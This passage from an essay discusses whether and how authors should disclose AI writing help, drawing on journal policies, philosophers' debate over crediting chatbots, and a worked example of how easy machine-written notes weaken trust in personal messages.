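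Hosseini and colleagues respond to three usual reasons for disclosure. The first is that it stops authors from taking credit for a machine's work. They reply that scientists also depend on word processors and the post office without thanking either, and that language models are becoming just as ordinary. The second is that it helps readers judge particular claims. For that, they argue, an author would have to record which sentences the program changed and in response to what prompt, but most will instead write one general sentence about ChatGPT, which does not show readers where to be careful. The third is that it helps editors apply their rules, but they say that no journal bans writing assistance and argue that a rule nobody can enforce is superfluous.

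Their best argument is that disclosure can bias reviewers. An editor or referee who reads that an author used AI to improve the English may guess that English is the author's second language and judge the paper more harshly. They propose a voluntary checkbox on the submission form, with options such as grammar checking and style enhancement. The answers would appear only after the journal had accepted the paper, which would prevent this bias during review, where it does the most damage, while still informing readers.

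The argument about enforcement is weaker. Journals cannot easily verify who contributed what to a paper either, but they still ask, and most authors presumably answer honestly. A rule about polishing would also be no harder to enforce than one about generated text, which Hosseini and colleagues do not propose dropping. The boundary between polishing and generating text is less firm than they suggest. They say that users who ask for better grammar and style will get just that, but Chen and Chen found that a simple request to polish a message could remove much of its hostility. *Nature* nevertheless draws the same line and does not require authors to declare "AI assisted copy editing".

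In *AI disclosure?*, Kelly Webb-Davies, an AI consultant at Oxford, answers the question of whether people should disclose machine help with "nunya", Australian slang for "none of your business". Language models help people who speak English as an additional language or speak a stigmatised variety of it, and neurodivergent people who find writing hard. Webb-Davies has ADHD and uses AI as an accessibility tool. She argues that, given the bias against machine-assisted prose, a duty to disclose would replace the prejudice these people already face with a new one.

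Webb-Davies adds that the burden falls unevenly. Experienced academics have told her privately that they often use AI but never declare it, because they write well enough to remove the traces. People with less skill, or without access to the best models, cannot hide their use so easily. Webb-Davies is open about her own use, and people have thanked her for this after talks because they are not in a position to be open safely themselves. She tries to look beyond a text's style and hold whoever signed it accountable for its content.

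Judging the content alone is a good way to read a grant application or a report. It does not work for a eulogy or an apology, because people also want to know about the writer. Webb-Davies's concern about stigma still applies to such messages, but a close friend who knows about the sender's difficulties with writing can better understand the help than an anonymous referee can.

Voluntary disclosure also suffers from what economists call adverse selection. When buyers cannot tell good goods from bad, they pay an average price, and honest sellers of good ones leave the market. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) applies the idea to science. Authors who disclose incur the penalty while those who keep quiet appear to have worked unaided, so even careful users learn to keep quiet, and readers can no longer infer anything from a lack of disclosure. The article therefore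 favours disclosure for each stage of the research, because a yes-or-no declaration does not distinguish an author who used a program to polish the English from one who used it to produce the statistical analysis.

Compulsory disclosure can fail in the same way. Schilke and Reimann warn that if a journal or employer requires disclosure but doesn't enforce it, only those who obey will suffer. They recommend enforcement, for instance with AI detectors. But detectors flag many texts that an author wrote and a model polished, so strict enforcement would fall hardest on the people Webb-Davies wants to protect. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) adds that researchers with the most important work have the most reputation to lose, and so the strongest reason to understate the help they had. They can do so without lying, since an author who explored an argument with a chatbot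 and then rewrote everything may come to think of the chatbot's part as scaffolding that no longer counts.

### How a chatbot should be credited

Douglas Portmore, the editor of *Ethics*, proposed demanding disclosure guidelines in an editorial that Daily Nous published in part, though he stressed that they were his own opinion and not yet the journal's policy. Under these guidelines, an author who gets an objection, or a reply to one, from a chatbot must cite the chatbot and should ideally also find and cite whoever first made the point. Wording taken from a chatbot belongs in quotation marks. Even an author who used a chatbot only for editing should add a note with the program's name and the date, much as one would thank a copyeditor.

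Brian Weatherson replied that supervisors constantly suggest better wording to doctoral students, and nobody puts it in quotation marks and cites the meeting where it was suggested. Anyone who accepts Portmore's rule must either change that custom or explain why a chatbot differs from a supervisor. David Wallace, another philosopher, wrote that he considers suggesting wording to students part of his job.

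Others thought the comparison unfair. A commenter named Kimberly pointed out that students have to interpret a supervisor's advice and work it into the text themselves, while a chatbot can supply a whole passage ready to paste, which is closer to quotation. Another commenter, NoNayNever, thought Portmore too lenient. They argued that answering objections is a central part of a philosopher's work, so an author who lets AI write the answers has let it do some of the philosophy, even if the author cites it.

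The commenters were partly discussing different kinds of help, which existing custom already distinguishes. Philosophers usually thank people in general terms for help with wording, and in a specific footnote for an objection. The same custom would require a footnote for a chatbot's objection and a short acknowledgement for its editing. Putting quotation marks around every borrowed phrase goes well beyond this, and would be unworkable for a sentence that the author and the program had revised several times. Portmore's demand that authors look for the original source is more useful, because it credits a person who deserves it. Earp and colleagues suggest the same remedy for ideas presented without their source.

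Like some publishers, Portmore also told referees not to upload manuscripts to an AI tool, to protect confidentiality. Richard Chappell replied that one paper would hardly affect a model. Kenny Easwaran replied that AI companies might still want an early look at some papers, such as one proposing a new test of AI consciousness.

### How trust can fall without anyone being caught

So far, trust has fallen after writers admitted to using machine help or were found out. It can also fall when neither happens, once recipients realise that thoughtful messages have become easy to produce.

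Suppose a woman has 100 acquaintances, half of whom care about her (these numbers are invented). When she is ill, 80 percent of those who care send a thoughtful note, and so do 20 percent of the others. She receives 40 notes from people who care and 10 from people who don't, so the chance that the sender of any one note cares is 40 out of 50, or 80 percent. Before the note arrived, that chance was 50 percent, so the note was good evidence that the sender cares.

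Now a program makes thoughtful notes almost effortless to write. The share of caring acquaintances who send one rises to 90 percent, because a few had been too busy or lost for words, and the share of those who don't care rises to 70 percent. She receives 45 notes from people who care and 35 from people who don't, so the chance that a given sender cares is 45 ÷ 80, or 56 percent. She has 30 more notes than before, but each is only slight evidence that its sender cares. Notes from the 40 people who would have written anyway also become weaker evidence, even if they all still write without help.

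Honest labels would solve this problem for the recipient. If only the extra notes are machine-written, 5 of them come from people who care and 25 from people who don't.

| What she receives | From people who care | From people who don't | Chance that the person cares |
|---|---|---|---|
| A note, before the program | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| A note, with the program and no labels | 45 | 35 | 56% |
| An unlabelled note, if all labels are honest | 40 | 10 | 80% |
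| A labelled note, if all labels are honest | 5 | 25 | 17% |
| No note, with the program | 5 | 15 | 25% |

An unlabelled note is as good as it ever was. But someone who sends a labelled one now looks less caring than someone who sends nothing, so hardly anyone would use the label, and the chance would go back to 56 percent. Disclosure would help everyone who writes unaided but would hurt the people who disclose.

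The 17 percent holds only if everyone who uses the program would otherwise have sent nothing. If half of the 40 devoted writers used it too, labelled notes would come from 25 people who care and 25 who don't, and the chance would be 50 percent. A kind note with a label would then be no evidence of whether the sender cares, which is close to what Khadpe and colleagues measured for apologies. The penalty for disclosure therefore depends on who people think uses the tools, and it should shrink if considerate people use them openly.

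For personal messages, this erosion is still mostly a prediction. Participants in Zhu and Molnar's experiments gave an unlabelled message the same credit as one they knew a person had written. If the woman in the example did the same, she would still believe that 80 percent of the senders cared when only 56 percent did. Her trust would be misplaced, but it would not have fallen. The evidence is firmer for scientific prose, where Kusumegi and colleagues found that complex writing was no longer a good sign among LLM-assisted preprints.

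### What people accept, and what may become normal

Labels that distinguish degrees of help have gone further in practice than other responses. *Nature*'s exemption for copyediting already makes this distinction. Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, note that the fan-fiction site AO3 offers authors a tag for work made with generative AI, and that the publishing platform Medium limits the distribution and earnings of AI-generated writing whose authors don't declare it. A commenter on Fairless's post proposed that everyone posting to the forum select from a menu how much AI they had used.

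Readers say they want AI use disclosed. Fang and colleagues cite a Trusting News survey of more than 6,000 people, in which 94 percent of news readers wanted journalists to disclose their use of AI. In a survey about brand advertising, 60 percent thought disclosure was necessary when AI writes product descriptions and taglines.

Fang and colleagues then tested what makes disclosure seem necessary. They asked 727 Americans each to imagine reading or writing one text, such as a job application, tutorial or story, and to say whether the writer needed to disclose the AI's help. People were more likely to say yes if the writer could not have produced the text alone, or had copied the AI's words with few changes, which raised the odds about two and a half times. Effort had no detectable effect. This is surprising after the experiments on love letters and apologies, but in those, people judged the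 sender, and none of Fang's situations was a personal message.

People assigned at random to imagine being the writer saw less need for disclosure than people assigned to imagine being the reader. Because chance decided who took which role, the difference comes from the role and not from the kind of person in it. When the writer had let the AI take the lead, writers' odds of calling disclosure necessary were 80 percent lower than readers'. If 80 percent of readers thought it necessary, for example, only about 44 percent of writers would. The gap almost closed when the writer had steered the AI towards a definite plan, because readers then saw less need for disclosure and writers saw slightly more.

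Other responses rely on things that a machine cannot easily supply, and some people already keep certain tasks for themselves. Eleven of the 13 teachers whom Farooq and colleagues interviewed did not use AI to encourage or comfort students, and one kept emotional conversations and meetings with parents face to face. Several government-school teachers would not let AI mark quizzes even when they had an answer key, because they expected students to look for signs of the teacher's own effort. The interviews covered a few teachers in one province and do not show that these habits are spreading.

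There is little evidence that people are returning to handwriting, and they can copy out a program's draft by hand. Personal detail seems a better sign of attention, though it becomes a weaker one as people give assistants access to their emails, photographs and old conversations. A spoken apology is harder to fake, but the person may have rehearsed it with a chatbot.

Readers may also rely more on what they already know about a writer. A journal editor, for instance, may trust an author whose earlier results have held up. Webb-Davies's approach of holding the named person accountable works best with such writers, because they have something to lose. It works badly for a new colleague, an unknown doctoral student or anyone else whose first message is all the reader has to go on. Kusumegi and colleagues fear this will happen in science, but nobody has yet measured whether editors or friends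 are changing how they judge.
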